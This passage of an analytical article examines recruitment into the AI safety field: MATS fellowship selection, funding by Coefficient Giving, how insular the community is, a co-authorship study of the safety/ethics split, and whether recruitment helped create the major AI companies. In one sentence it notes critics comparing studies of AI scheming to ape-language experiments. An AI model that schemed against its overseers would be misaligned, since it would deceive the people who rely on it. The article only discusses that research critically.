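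In MATS's alumni survey, 30 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this keen would probably have entered the field anyway. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that MATS mainly aimed to get strong people into the field as fast as possible, so it deliberately chose the strongest applicants. He was reluctant to choose among good applicants by lottery because advanced AI might be only a few years away and each round mattered. That is a fair reason not to run a lottery, but MATS could still look up what its rejected applicants did next.

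Coefficient Giving's recruitment team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and Bergal wants more people to work on recruitment. She thinks many of the people research and policy organizations are hiring could achieve more by starting or joining a recruitment organization, since someone who brings in one equally able person nearly doubles their own effect. *Now What* objects that if everyone followed this advice, nobody would do the safety work itself. The shortage of supervisors strengthens this objection, because a senior researcher who leaves to run a programme may leave a few beginners without a mentor. As a compromise, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suggests that researchers stay in their jobs but spend more of their time on recruitment.

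### How closed is the community?

Employers who rely on trusted references will mostly hire people their acquaintances already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen members for a new team, told Transformer that applicants he knew were "just so much easier" because he had to investigate strangers first. Choosing familiar applicants saves time but favours people who have already been to the right workshops.

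In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors published a study of how the AI safety community develops and keeps itself going. They examined its "epistemic culture", meaning the habits by which a community produces knowledge and decides what to believe. They concluded from its forums, careers advice, forecasts, papers and prizes that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a single community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge support each other.

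A forecast that very powerful AI will arrive soon can give careers advisers a reason to recommend AI safety over other problems. A new recruit may then write a paper and post it on a forum, where readers who share the forecast discuss it. Prizes can also draw in people with no previous interest. The study illustrates the result with an imaginary student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models, by which point the same community has informed most of the student's major decisions.

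Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed Ahmed about the reasons for the study. Ahmed had watched Sam Bankman-Fried's money reach an already close-knit community in 2022 and wanted to know how outsiders joined it. Some came for funding. The Future Fund paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and Ahmed thought they saw this as an ordinary grant and did not ask what the donors hoped to achieve. She had also seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Several people told her they disagreed with some of the movement's ideas but liked the community, as McAdam and colleagues would expect of people who get friendship and esteem from a group.

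The study explains well how the parts fit together, but it doesn't measure how many people entered AI safety this way or whether the field is more closed than other young specialties. It also began before the large increase in applicants.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate research on AI safety was from research on AI ethics, which deals with harms such as bias and unfair treatment. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 that were about safety or ethics. They labelled a paper "safety" if it matched only safety keywords, "ethics" if it matched only ethics keywords, and "mixed" otherwise. They labelled each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers, and examined who had written with whom.

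Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, either safety or ethics, compared with about half if these authors had chosen partners at random. Few people connected the two fields. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher.

The division is real but probably shallower than these figures suggest. Just over half of the authors in the network were mixed, and the published percentages are consistent only if the 83.1 per cent excludes their collaborations. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the top 1 per cent still lay on 52.9 per cent of the chains, so most of that concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. On the other hand, they excluded preprints and forum posts, where the most isolated part of the AI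 safety community publishes. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas had already called the split between ethics and alignment a false binary in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2023).

### The case for working apart

Transformer describes what AI safety researchers lost by working outside universities. Specialists in language technology complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models don't engage with earlier research, and so reinvent existing methods. Other researchers compared studies of scheming by AI systems with attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what they saw. A small, overlapping set of authors who already believed that very powerful AI might come soon had written most of the papers on scheming. The field also gave up some of the public trust that peer review and years of training earn scientists.

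Shared funding also connects the community. Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, and it is the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in the article.

AI safety researchers had reasons to leave academia. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that most academics considered their work "very fringe" until recently. A doctoral student in 2012 could hardly have found a supervisor for it, so a separate community may have been the only way to begin. Academic publishing is also slow for such a fast-moving field. The fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research compared three months in frontier AI to three years elsewhere. Universities can't afford the computers needed to train the largest models, and peer review in computer science is often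 poor, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT.

The first of these reasons is becoming weaker. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, called AI safety a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students. The argument from speed is still good, but it only justifies publishing before review and doesn't explain why nobody checks the results later. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations properly. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded the papers alone, but the result suggests that independent checks are uncommon.

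A separate community can also overlook people who already have the skills it needs. Żurek wrote that almost no pools of candidates outside AI safety had experience in building a field. When a commenter questioned this, she replied that such people exist but are hard to find because they have no common job title or meeting place. Another commenter thought AI safety organizations might be looking in the wrong places, and pointed to the Sierra Club, an American environmental organization that is over 130 years old and has millions of members, and to labour, religious and voter registration movements, which have tens of thousands of organizers.

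Insiders disagree about whether to open the movement to the wider public. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a mass movement might drop existential risk in favour of more popular causes, and could damage the credibility of the field's experts. Alex McCoy, who works for a political advocacy group, answered that Congress will pass laws on AI in any case, and that organized voters will shape them.

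### Did recruitment help to create the AI companies?

Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, has compared the situation in AI to one in which people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. A commenter under Bergal's post argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all, loosely speaking, came out of efforts to interest people in existential risk. If the companies are counted as results of those efforts, the commenter argued, recruitment has probably done much more harm than good so far.

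The philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of these circles, made a similar argument in the interview with Hendrix. Two of DeepMind's founders had a long history in the movement, and Torres thinks these founders started the company because they had learned from the movement that superintelligence would be the turning point of human history. Torres also said that Yudkowsky helped get DeepMind founded and funded, and that Sam Altman credits Yudkowsky with getting him and many others interested in building superintelligence.

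The objection can apply only to some kinds of recruitment, because of when the companies were founded. DeepMind was founded in 2010, before universities had any effective altruism groups, and OpenAI in 2015, when such groups were still few and mostly discussed charity. Yudkowsky's writing and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* are much more likely to have influenced the founders of these two companies than any club or course. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had closer links to effective altruism. Anyone can read a book or blog, and a reader who accepts that superintelligence is possible may decide to build it.

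Bergal answered that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with everything else that followed, including the community now working on catastrophic risks. She doubts the companies sped up AI enough to matter. She thinks that without the movement, the world would face the same dangers with less understanding and less time for useful preparation. She also thinks future recruitment can hardly speed up AI, because so much money and interest are going into it anyway.

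Her first point is fair, but it implies that both the benefits and the harms were larger without showing which were greater. Her second depends on how quickly AI would have developed without these companies, which nobody can check. Her third point is the strongest, and it means that a critic could be right about the past and still support recruitment now.

According to a reply from MATS, eight of its alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. The effects would cancel out if one more capabilities researcher did as much harm as eight safety researchers do good. The reply assumed instead that one typical safety researcher makes up for about 100 capabilities researchers, or perhaps only ten. On either assumption, MATS does far more good than harm.

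An earlier survey of MATS alumni found 49 per cent working or interning in alignment and 1.4 per cent in capabilities, a ratio of 35 to one. The earlier and later counts may differ because they used different categories, and also because some people may move into capabilities work years after a fellowship, which an early survey would miss.

The ratio has two other weaknesses. It gives everyone equal weight, although the objection is mostly about a few founders, and one person who starts a leading AI company could have more effect than hundreds of ordinary researchers. Relying on it also means assuming that safety jobs reduce the danger, but some commenters thought that making today's models more reliable could help companies deploy more powerful ones before anyone knows how to control them.

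Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks it plausible but not obvious that recruitment has done more harm than good. He distinguishes programmes that send people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI from those that put people in a position to help others understand what is going on. Anthropic runs a fellowship, and more than 35 per cent of its past fellows have joined the company full-time to work on safety. Someone counting job titles would call all of these hires successes, but someone applying Habryka's distinction would doubt at least some of them.
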